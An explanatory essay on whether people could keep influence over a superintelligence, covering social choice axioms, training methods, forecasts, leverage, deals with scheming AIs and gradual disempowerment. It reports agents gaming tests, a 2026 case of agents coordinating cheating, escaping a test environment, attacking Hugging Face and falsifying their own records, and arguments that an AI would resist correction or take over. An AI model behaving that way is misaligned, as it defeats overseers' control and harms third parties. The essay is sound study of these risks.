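# Can ordinary people's preferences influence a superintelligence?

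## What does it mean for a person's preferences to influence an AI?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Nobody has built one, but some companies openly aim to. Meta created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and the start-up Safe Superintelligence works only on this goal. Many people fear that once a superintelligence exists, what ordinary people want will make no difference to what happens.

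A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. People state some preferences, show others through their choices, and would form others only after reflection, and these may conflict. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match human intentions or values, but the definition doesn't specify whose. A system can be fully aligned with the wishes of the company that trained it while taking no account of anyone else's.

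### Getting what you want and affecting what you get

"Making a difference" covers two things that usually occur together. Preference satisfaction means the outcome is the one a person prefers, whatever caused it. Influence means the outcome would have been different if the person's preferences had been different.

Suppose three tenants share a heating system. Two of them want it at 19 degrees and the third wants 22. If the factory locked the thermostat at 19, two of the three get the temperature they want, but none of them influences it, because it would stay at 19 even if all three wanted 22. If a majority vote sets the thermostat instead, the temperature is still 19, but it would switch to 22 if either of those two tenants changed her mind. An observer who looked only at the temperature could not tell the two arrangements apart.

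People's preferences can also influence a system without getting them what they want. A thermostat that always picked the less popular setting would respond to the tenants' wishes but disappoint most of them every time.

With a superintelligence, the gap could become very wide. The forum post *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* describes a system that understands people better than they understand themselves and can achieve whatever it aims for. Its builders might have given it good aims, so that people live well and even keep the experience of deliberating and deciding. According to the post, human control would still be an illusion, because the last choice that mattered was the builders' choice of aims.

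Whether people would also lose influence, as defined above, depends on something the post leaves open, namely what those aims refer to. If the builders wrote in a fixed list of the things people valued at the time, a later change of mind changes nothing. If the aim is to bring about whatever people currently prefer, a change of mind still changes the result, even when the system predicted it. (This assumes that the system does not shape the preferences themselves, which is a separate problem.)

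Influence over an AI is worth having largely because somebody may have got its settings wrong, or the right settings may change. One reader of the post asked why anyone would want to control a system that already shares our values. Another replied that he doesn't make the big decisions today either, so it matters little to him whether flawed officials or a machine makes them, and the machine would at least decide well. He is right that most people have little influence now, but both readers assume that the system shares people's values and will continue to. The locked thermostat serves its building well until one of the two tenants who like 19 degrees changes her mind. After that, the setting is wrong for the majority and no tenant can change it.

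### A system as a function of people's preferences

A formal version of this idea comes from Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of procedures that turn many people's preferences into one decision. They treat a deployed AI system as a function:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

X is the input, such as a user's question. P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects, and Y is the output. One example is a chatbot that helps secondary-school students choose a degree. The education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions (P₁). Parents' associations want it to include scholarships and admission requirements (P₂). Eight educational institutions each want it to feature their own agenda prominently (P₃ to P₁₀). A student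 asks what to study if she likes video games (X), and the chatbot lists the top three computer science degrees in the country (Y). One can then ask how well that answer respects each of the ten preferences.

A stated preference in this model can be as informal as a sentence of instructions. It only has to provide some way of comparing two outputs, where Y₁ ≽ᵢ Y₂ means that person i finds Y₁ at least as good as Y₂ for the given input. The list of stakeholders deliberately excludes the developer, because the developer chooses the function f. Bachmann and colleagues remark that many current systems ignore the P's or have no place for them, and they compare this to an extreme form of dictatorship.

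Person i influences the output if replacing Pᵢ with some other preference, while keeping everything else the same, changes Y. Most AI systems' answers to the same question vary by chance, so two different outputs don't prove influence. To test for it, one has to run the system many times with each preference and compare the distributions of answers.

Social choice theorists judge such functions by axioms, which are properties a good procedure should have. Three axioms matter most for this subject.

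Equal treatment, or anonymity, requires that the result not depend on who holds which preference. This rules out a dictator but doesn't guarantee ordinary people any influence, because a system that ignores everyone also meets the requirement. If f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) depends only on X, all n people are treated equally, but none of them affects the result. Bachmann and colleagues also doubt whether equal treatment is always the right requirement, since an AI system may affect some people far more than others.

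Unanimity requires that if everybody prefers Y₁ to Y₂, and the system could output Y₁, it does not output Y₂. The locked thermostat violates this requirement because it stays at 19 degrees when all three tenants want 22.

Participation requires that stating a preference never makes the outcome worse for the person who states it. In symbols, for every person i,

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ≽ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ)

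where the right-hand side is the output when person i stays silent. Some well-known voting rules break this condition, and theorists call the result the no-show paradox: a voter would have done better to stay at home. An AI system could break it in a more sinister way, by using what people reveal to advance its own objective. Imagine a shopping assistant that learns that a customer badly wants one brand, and raises the price.

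The table shows what these axioms do and do not guarantee by comparing five rules when the three tenants want A, A and B. Any ties go to A.

| Rule | Output | Tenants satisfied | Who could change the output alone | Equal treatment | Unanimity | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | Two | Nobody | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whatever tenant 1 wants | A | Two | Tenant 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
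| Majority vote | A | Two | Tenant 1 or tenant 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B only if all want B | A | Two | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The less popular option | B | One | Tenant 1 or tenant 2 | Yes | No | No |

Four of the five rules give the same output and satisfy the same two people, but depending on the rule, nobody, one person, or either of two people can influence the output. The rule that always outputs A passes participation, because speaking up changes nothing and so cannot hurt. It fails only unanimity. Unanimity is a weak requirement, since it guarantees only that all the tenants together can change the output. The rule that outputs B only when everyone wants B passes all three axioms, yet no tenant alone can change the output in this case. A stronger axiom, the majority criterion, excludes that rule by requiring the system to follow any strict majority.

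A well-known weakness of majority voting is that it can repeatedly leave the same people without influence. The third tenant is unsatisfied and has no influence on this decision. If the same three people vote the same way on thirty questions, she loses all thirty. Bachmann and colleagues discuss a remedy called proportionality, under which a group that makes up x per cent of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least x per cent of the decisions. The third tenant should then be able to influence at least ten of the thirty.

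Nobody can prove that a large AI model satisfies an axiom for every possible input, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations over a set of test cases. One of their tests compares the output that takes people's preferences into account with f(X), the output that ignores them. If the people consulted would rather have had f(X), their input has made things worse. The same comparison can serve as a crude test of influence. If the two outputs never differ by more than chance, consulting people had no effect.

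### How developers make a model, and where preferences enter

The function model describes a finished system, but preferences can also influence how developers make f. A system that always outputs A may do so because its developer asked ten thousand people beforehand and most of them said A. Those people influenced the system while it was being made, but anyone who comes to it later has no influence on it, even if its behaviour happens to match her wishes.

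Current chatbots run on large language models, which developers build in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and computer code, repeatedly predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, and a helpful answer is only one of the ways it might continue a question.

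Developers then narrow this range. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare two or more responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a separate reward model that predicts which responses raters prefer. The main model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards responses that score well. The raters never see most of the responses their judgements influence.

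Some developers also train on a constitution, or model specification, a written statement of how their models should behave. In one method, the model drafts a response, criticizes the draft using a principle from the document, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten version. An AI model can also compare responses in place of human raters, using the written principles. Developers combine these methods in different ways. A constitution shifts influence away from people who judge single responses and towards whoever writes the document or has a say in its wording.

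Bachmann and colleagues argue that preferences could enter at each of these stages and at several others. Before training, the people affected could decide whether to allow the system, or on what conditions. For example, they might approve software that filters job applications only if its measured bias stays below a limit, set at the median of the limits they each ask for. If three people ask for 1, 2 and 5 per cent, the limit is 2 per cent. It stays at 2 per cent if the third person asks for 50 instead, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

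The next opportunity for influence is the choice of data. In a loose sense, everyone who has written something online has already contributed to pretraining, but removing one person's writing would change the model only slightly, and in no direction that she could have predicted or intended. Bachmann and colleagues cite research on a related complaint, that people who supply data through online reviews or image puzzles often do not know they are contributing and have no say over the terms. People would have more influence if they had a say over which sources the developer includes and which it filters out.

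The developer also chooses the labels that annotators apply to data, the model's architecture, and the objective that training optimises. Few members of the public have views on architecture itself, but they may well have views on what it affects, such as how much energy the system uses or whether anyone can explain its decisions. RLHF and the constitution come next, and at these stages a preference can directly affect behaviour. Then somebody decides whether the finished system is good enough to release. Once it is running, somebody decides which outside information it draws on and which principles constrain its answers.

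According to Bachmann and colleagues, a small number of decision-makers currently settle most of these questions. When developers do derive a model's values from outside groups, they often combine the answers using improvised methods that they haven't checked against axioms like those above. A preference that enters at one stage can also lose its effect at another. For instance, raters may reward candour, but a rule that the developer adds at run time may then suppress it.

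### How near superintelligence is

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is a finding by the research group METR that progress at the AI company Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as its historical pace. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data behind that finding, and its rival OpenAI found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No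 Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker abilities than the short forecasts imply. Surveys point to later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2050 as the likely year if so. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, said 2047. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a lower bar than superintelligence. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI researchers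 who answered another survey in December 2024 gave even odds that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Both surveys predate METR's finding, and Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), found that superforecasters were among those who had most underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. The long forecasts therefore deserve some discount. The short ones do too, because they rely heavily on figures that outsiders cannot inspect.

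## Why might people have no leverage over a superintelligence?

Leverage is influence based on something the other party needs or fears. A bus company listens to its drivers because the buses don't run without them, and a government listens to voters because they can remove it. People who fear that their wishes will stop mattering mostly fear losing leverage. A superintelligence might not need anything people can supply or fear anything they can do. If so, when it arrives matters less than how far its abilities exceed everyone else's.

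### How people get others to listen

People now get others to take their wishes into account through force, labour and trade, law, persuasion, and goodwill. All five have mostly worked between parties of roughly similar ability.

The most obvious leverage people would lose is force. People can riot, refuse orders or go to war, and for now they can also switch a computer off. These threats count for little against an opponent that plans better, builds better weapons and runs its own power stations. The AI researcher Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people would still be a nuisance, because they could build another superintelligence, which could be a real rival to the first. A superintelligence would then have a reason to disarm people, even though they would be too weak to deter it. A commenter on his post replied that several superintelligent police could guard each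 person without using much energy compared with the human body itself. Guarding people this way would remove one motive for killing them, but it wouldn't restore their ability to make a credible threat.

Having several superintelligences might not give people leverage, although small parties sometimes gain it by playing larger ones off against each other. Another commenter pointed to colonial history, in which European powers fought one another constantly and still took other people's land. Others doubt that AIs would coordinate any more easily than people do. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped to develop RLHF, thinks a contest between AIs would be especially dangerous for bystanders. In a war, a lead of a few days can decide who wins, and an AI might gain that lead by seizing what people need to live.

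Law works because courts, police and most citizens enforce it, and because offenders need things from society, such as employers, customers and bank accounts. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks this dependence matters more than the usual argument for AI risk allows. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans, because most of a modern person's power comes from shared knowledge and institutions. People could withhold some of that power from AI systems by refusing them property, wages and votes. In her view, intelligence also doesn't reliably bring power even now. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

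Grace's examples are strongest against the idea that a few systems slightly cleverer than people would quickly take over. She accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over. Christiano described a case between these two in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast. If machines do nearly all the important thinking, he said, it is as if every human being had ten bad employees. Social arrangements might still stop the machines from getting what they want, but his best guess was that the outcome would follow the machines' wishes rather than ours.

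Persuasion works by telling people something they didn't know, or by appealing to something they already care about. A superintelligence would presumably know the facts already, and appealing to its conscience would work only if it had one. It would probably be much better at persuading people than they would be at persuading it, since it could exploit the biases in human judgement.

People may have only a superintelligence's goodwill to rely on, which isn't leverage because it doesn't depend on the superintelligence needing or fearing them. According to one reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the number of American horses fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959. There are now about 6.65 million, although few of them pull loads. Soares observes that the remaining horses exist because some people like having them.

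### Why almost any goal could bring conflict

Having no leverage over someone is harmless if they have no reason to interfere with you. Most people have no leverage over the residents of a distant town and never notice. Anyone who argues that having no leverage over a superintelligence is dangerous must therefore explain why it would interfere with people. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

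An AI with any of a wide range of goals has a reason to acquire resources, keep running and protect its goal from being changed, even if it isn't hostile to anyone. An AI that wants to prove a difficult theorem can use more computers, and so can one that wants to make paperclips. Either is less likely to achieve its original goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but they will fight over energy if both projects are short of it.

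Bostrom also concluded in *Superintelligence* that if the first superintelligence gains a decisive lead over everyone else, it will have both a reason to stop people from correcting it and the means to do so. He argued that nobody could fix its problems after release, as software companies normally do, so its makers would have to get its goals right beforehand. This conclusion assumes that the system gains a decisive lead, that its goals always benefit from more resources, and that its makers haven't managed to build it to accept correction, which is a separate problem.

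Grace doubts that advanced AI will have the kind of goals this argument needs. The dangerous case is a system that consistently picks whatever action best serves one overall objective. She describes a large class of systems, which she calls weak pseudo-agents, that push towards some result without doing this. For example, a household robot could reliably tidy the house by running on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would not look for strange new ways to tidy houses, and nothing in it would make it more single-minded. Customers might well prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in ways nobody foresaw. If single-minded optimisers cause damage, buyers also have a reason to avoid them.

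Many goals also have deadlines. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game gains nothing by working to play better next year. Even for open-ended goals, taking over the world requires effort and resources. Grace would like some good romance, and world domination might help with that, but it would take so much effort that she never considers it. She grants that it would be easier for an AI, but says nobody has shown that it would be easy enough to be worthwhile.

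She also applies the same argument to corporations instead of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare and can do things that no individual can. They cause real problems but haven't ended the world. The comparison supports her argument less than it first seems to, because corporations consist of people and need workers and customers. This gives people kinds of leverage over corporations that they might not have over a superintelligence.

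In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, argues against hoping for an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence, checking for errors and trying other routes. His example is a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model on a hacking exercise that was broken because a piece of software had failed to start. The model found a fault in the surrounding test system and restarted the software in a way that made it output the answer.

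A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) on another set of hacking exercises. Some of the tasks mistakenly had no legitimate solution. Investigators from METR and the research group Redwood Research found that more than 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate cheating. Hundreds of them left the test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some falsified the records of their own actions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in a September interview that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group.

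The search for better internet access is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, since nobody had asked for it and better access helps with almost any task. The incident also counts against Grace's suggestion that commercial systems would rarely do anything shocking. It is much weaker evidence for a takeover. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercise's scoring program worked, a narrow, short-term aim. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI traced it to its own agents and moved to contain them, so people still had the power to stop the system. Nobody knows whether more capable agents would have long-term goals, so the incident doesn't settle that part of Grace's doubt.

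### Could people pay their way?

Some economists and commentators reply that people would keep one kind of leverage, because even a far more capable party gains from trade. They rely on comparative advantage, a principle usually credited to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Yudkowsky, who thinks the reply fails, illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

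| | Freedonia makes | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania makes | Sylvania's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 30 hot dogs, 30 buns | 26 | 30 hot dogs, 30 buns | 50 |
| With trade | 15 hot dogs, 60 buns | 25 | 45 hot dogs, no buns | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia sends 30 buns to Sylvania and gets 15 hot dogs back. Both countries end up with what they wanted for less work, even though Freedonia is better at making everything. This works because Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. In the time each country takes to make 10 hot dogs, Freedonia could have made more than 22 buns and Sylvania only 15.

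In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith applies this to AI. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour of medicine, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it for medicine would waste $1,000. It therefore makes sense to leave the appointment to the human doctor, even though the AI is five times better at it. Smith argues that cheaper computing power doesn't change this, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for it. As long as somebody has to choose where to use AI, there will be some work that it isn't worth using AI for.

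Both sides can gain from a trade even if one side's gain is too small to live on. Suppose a woman's work is worth $60 a day to a firm run by machines, and the land and energy that keep her alive cost $20 a day, so she can live on her wage. Then machines become able to earn $200 a day from the same land and energy, and the price rises to $200. Her work is still worth $60 to the firm, and both sides still gain from hiring her, but she can no longer afford the land and energy she needs to survive.

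Smith accepts this. His argument works only if something limits AI but not people, such as a shortage of computer chips. People also need energy and land, and if AI could turn any amount of energy into more AI, its owners might bid up the price until people starved. He notes that agribusiness already uses most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short. He takes some comfort from the cost of a chip factory, which doubles about every four years for reasons that have little to do with energy. He also wants laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can use. That is sensible while governments can enforce such laws, but it means trade protects people only if law or force does too.

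Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gives the standard economic model of the problem. Total output Y depends on technology A, labour L and capital K, such as factories and roads:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour:

wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ

Because a is less than 1, more labour means a lower wage if nothing else changes. An AI that can replace people in every task adds to the labour supply, L. For example, if a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and AI multiplies the labour supply by 100 while technology and capital stay the same, the wage falls by 84 per cent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage returns to its original level. But some inputs, such as land, don't grow with investment. If land has an exponent of 0.1 and capital 0.3, the wage falls by 37 per cent even when labour and capital both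 grow a hundredfold. Technology would have to become 58 per cent more productive to offset that fall.

Technological progress might well keep wages up for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett expects the long run to be worse, because technology can't improve forever. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages rarely stayed below subsistence, because workers starved and the resulting shortage of labour pushed wages back up. With AI in the market, the lower limit would be the cost of running an AI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person. Barnett puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

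In this model the wage is also a measure of leverage, since it equals what the economy would lose if one worker stopped working. Barnett stresses that people might still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. All of those depend on somebody respecting their property or caring about them, so they can't replace the leverage that work used to provide. (Wages could also collapse if every AI obeyed its owner, which raises problems of its own.)

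A more basic difficulty is that Ricardo's result assumes each side can refuse to trade, since it compares trading with being left alone. The post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines an England that conquers Portugal and forces its people to make wine or cloth. The conqueror would still assign each country the work it does relatively well, but the Portuguese might gain nothing from it. Horses never agreed to exchange labour for hay, and they could not opt out when cars arrived. A superintelligence that could seize people's land and labour would trade for them only if trading took fewer resources than seizing them.

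A superintelligence might not want human labour even for free, because supervision, delay and mistakes can make help worth less than nothing. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a chess program now plays worse with a human partner than alone. A reader of the post about horses compared human workers to a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 of ingredients. Some human contributions might still be useful, but the argument that a superintelligence would trade with people needs enough of them to support billions of people.

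### Deals and legal rights

If an AI will one day be able to take what it wants, people might do better to make a deal with it first. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that today's law makes this nearly impossible and leaves both sides in a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are illustrative, and each cell lists the result for people first, then the result for the AI.

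| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An attack here means trying to destroy the other side or disable it permanently, for example by deleting the AI. Whatever the AI does, people do better by attacking. They get 4 instead of 3 if the AI is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if it attacks. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1 each, when peace would have given them 3 each.

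*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems the private-law rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AIs could then trade in many small transactions, and each side would have something to lose. If every further year of trade adds 1 to each side's result in the illustration, an attack still brings 4, but peace brings 5 after two years and 13 after ten. An earlier abstract of the paper adds that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one that protects some animals, would have little effect. That seems correct, since such a right gives an AI no income that depends on people's survival.

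An AI has less reason to trade with people instead of attacking them as it becomes more capable, because it gains less from each year of trade and risks less by attacking. If it can win outright, nobody is left to punish it, and it can keep everything that trade would have brought. Legal rights could therefore help most in a middle period, when AI systems are useful and possibly dangerous but still depend on human cooperation.

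Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs that secretly work against their developers but are still too weak to have a good chance of taking over. The developers may retrain such an AI or replace it with a system that shares neither side's goals. They could offer it something, such as future resources to use for its own aims, in return for admitting those aims and helping them guard against later systems. An AI that could take over by itself would probably refuse, or would demand a substantial share of control over the future.

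In a deal between humans and an AI, each side needs a reason to believe the other. The AI has good reason to be suspicious because, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains, humans control much of what it sees and remembers, so it can't easily tell a real offer from a test. It will want better terms to make up for the risk that humans don't keep their side of the deal. Developers who want later models to believe them have a reason to keep their promises to earlier models and to avoid lying to those models during negotiations.

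*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests a way around AIs' lack of legal rights. The developer signs an ordinary contract with another person, who promises to act for the AI. Courts already enforce contracts between humans, so the AI has to trust only that person and the survival of the legal system. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so neither side has to trust anyone for decades.

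Proposals to pay early AIs are among the few that give people real leverage, but that leverage lasts only while developers control the resources. If people gave up that control in return for an AI's promise to look after them, no court could make the AI keep its promise, so it would do so only if it wanted to.

### Is a little goodwill enough?

The last hope is that an AI would care about people a little, which might be enough for it to spare them. Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't send a stranger $77 unless he wants to, even though he can afford it.

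Commenting on Soares's post, Christiano similarly estimates that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one in a billion. He expects that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that even a very faint preference for sparing humanity would be enough to save it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, helping strangers and honouring gods they doubt exist. Minds form their preferences in messy ways, and he finds it hard to believe that an AI would feel nothing at all about the civilisation that made it.

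A small preference could be enough. Suppose people reach 99 per cent of their maximum satisfaction with 1 per cent of all resources, because food, safety, company and leisure take up little of the total. Suppose also that the AI's satisfaction is proportional to its share. If people get 1 per cent and the AI gets 99 per cent, both reach 99 per cent of their maximum satisfaction.

Suppose the AI chooses the split alone, giving people's satisfaction a weight of w and its own other aims a weight of 1 − w. If people would have zero satisfaction with nothing, handing over the 1 per cent adds 0.99w to the AI's total and subtracts 0.01(1 − w), so the gain is larger than the loss whenever w is above 0.01. If people needed only a billionth of all resources to be as satisfied, a weight of about a billionth would be enough. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* noted that some AIs may also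 have limited wants, so developers could secure their cooperation by offering very little.

Soares cares mainly about what humanity could do with the rest of the universe, so he would consider getting only a billionth of it a disaster. Another commenter answered that most people care much more about whether they and their families live. Avoiding extinction and getting a small, comfortable share would give them nearly everything they care about.

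Even Christiano thinks that if AI systems took over, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that billions of people would die. He worries less about plain indifference than about war between AIs, threats by weaker AIs that need to force people to back down, and AIs whose preferences conflict with human life. Another participant settled on a 40 per cent chance that more than half of humanity would die and a 20 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent would. Both say these are rough personal guesses.

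Soares accepts that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he thinks it would probably build an improved copy and not keep the originals. He and Yudkowsky develop this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. Even people who love nature might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise edit them first. An AI with a slight wish for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples rather than predictions. They claim that there are far more ways to almost care about people than ways to care that people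 would welcome.

The arithmetic above doesn't resolve this objection because it is based on the assumption that w applies to people's actual satisfaction. If w applies to something else, increasing it only produces more of the wrong thing.

Grace doubts that an AI's values would differ so much from ours. Yudkowsky once argued that leaving a single element out of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future in which one perfect moment repeats forever. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but AI systems trained on thousands of photographs hardly ever do. If they learn values as well as they learn faces, the errors could be small enough to live with. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour during training is weak evidence of what a system will do once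 it has far more options. The comparison with faces doesn't address this, because picture generators aren't tested with the power to change the world.

The faces are good evidence that AI can learn a complicated human concept, but poor evidence that an AI will act on it, since a model may understand exactly what people want and pursue something else. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written by someone about to join Anthropic, takes a more moderate view. It argues that AIs with alien motives might prove reliable enough in practice, but that counting on them to turn down power would be extremely dangerous. Present evidence supports at most about this much confidence in a superintelligence's goodwill.

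Even if the AI cared about what people currently want, rather than a fixed list of what they once valued, their wishes would influence only how it used the small share it set aside for them. They would still have no way to make it keep caring.

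## Could people lose influence even if AI systems obey their owners?

Suppose every AI system does what its owner wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could still gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in all three. This process, which they call gradual disempowerment, requires no attack by machines or sudden jump in their abilities.

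People keep large institutions working for them through explicit controls, such as votes and the choice of what to buy. They also have implicit controls, meaning the leverage they get because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its workers healthy and its courts honest, even if its ministers care about neither. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. AI that does people's work would remove the implicit controls. People would still have votes and money to spend, and most of the dispute about the thesis is over whether these would be enough.

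### The economy

In the economy, AI would replace people as workers and then as the managers and investors who decide what firms do. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model, growth stalls without "bottleneck" work but can continue without "supplementary" work. As computing power expands, firms automate all the bottleneck work and may leave some of the supplementary work to people. Workers then earn what it would cost to have computers do the same work.

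A stripped-down version shows what follows. Let Q be the amount of computing power, L the number of workers, c the computing power that could do one worker's job, and p the output from one unit of computing power. Then

output = p · (Q + c · L)

wage = p · c

labour's share of income = c · L / (Q + c · L)

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and one unit of computing power can do the work of one worker. If the economy also has 100 units of computing power, workers earn half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they earn 1 per cent. Their wage is the same in both cases, but a general strike would stop half of all output in the first case and 1 per cent in the second.

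Workers fare better in Restrepo's model than in Barnett's, where a shortage of land can push wages below subsistence. Restrepo finds that average wages would end up higher than they were before AI could do everything. Fortune's report on his paper (2026) calls the long-run limit on wages low, which is true at least relative to the size of the economy. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a commentary on Restrepo's paper, describes its results as predictions about a world with abundant computing resources, so they are less informative about the years before computing power becomes plentiful.

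People also influence the economy by buying things, since firms make what customers will pay for. In the example, output grows fiftyfold while workers' income stays the same. Workers can buy as much as before, but 99 per cent of income now goes to whoever owns the computers, so firms would design most of their products for those owners.

### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Suppose it costs a government 15 a year to serve its citizens well, with good schools, clinics and courts. If it neglects them, they work less, hide income or emigrate, and the government loses a quarter of its revenue from wages. The numbers below are illustrative.

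| | Tax from wages | Tax from AI and other capital | Revenue lost through neglect | Cost of serving people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Partway | 40 | 160 | 10 | 15 |
| Full automation | 4 | 996 | 1 | 15 |

Before automation, neglecting people would save the government 15 but lose it 20, so it serves them. Once wage taxes fall below 60, neglecting them would save more than it loses. By the end, the government is ten times richer and could serve everyone for 1.5 per cent of its revenue, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

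Elections can give ministers another reason not to neglect people, because voters keep their legal power whether or not anyone needs their labour. Suppose ministers value office at 30 a year and lose it if they neglect people. Neglect would then cost them 31 even after full automation, so they would keep spending the 15.

But ministers could also rig the election, and the vote's strength depends partly on the people who have to carry out the government's orders. Suppose rigging costs 50 when it takes thousands of clerks and police officers, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist, and 5 once obedient machines can do it. Before automation, rigging the vote and neglecting people would cost 70 in total. After full automation it would cost 6, less than the 15 needed to serve people.

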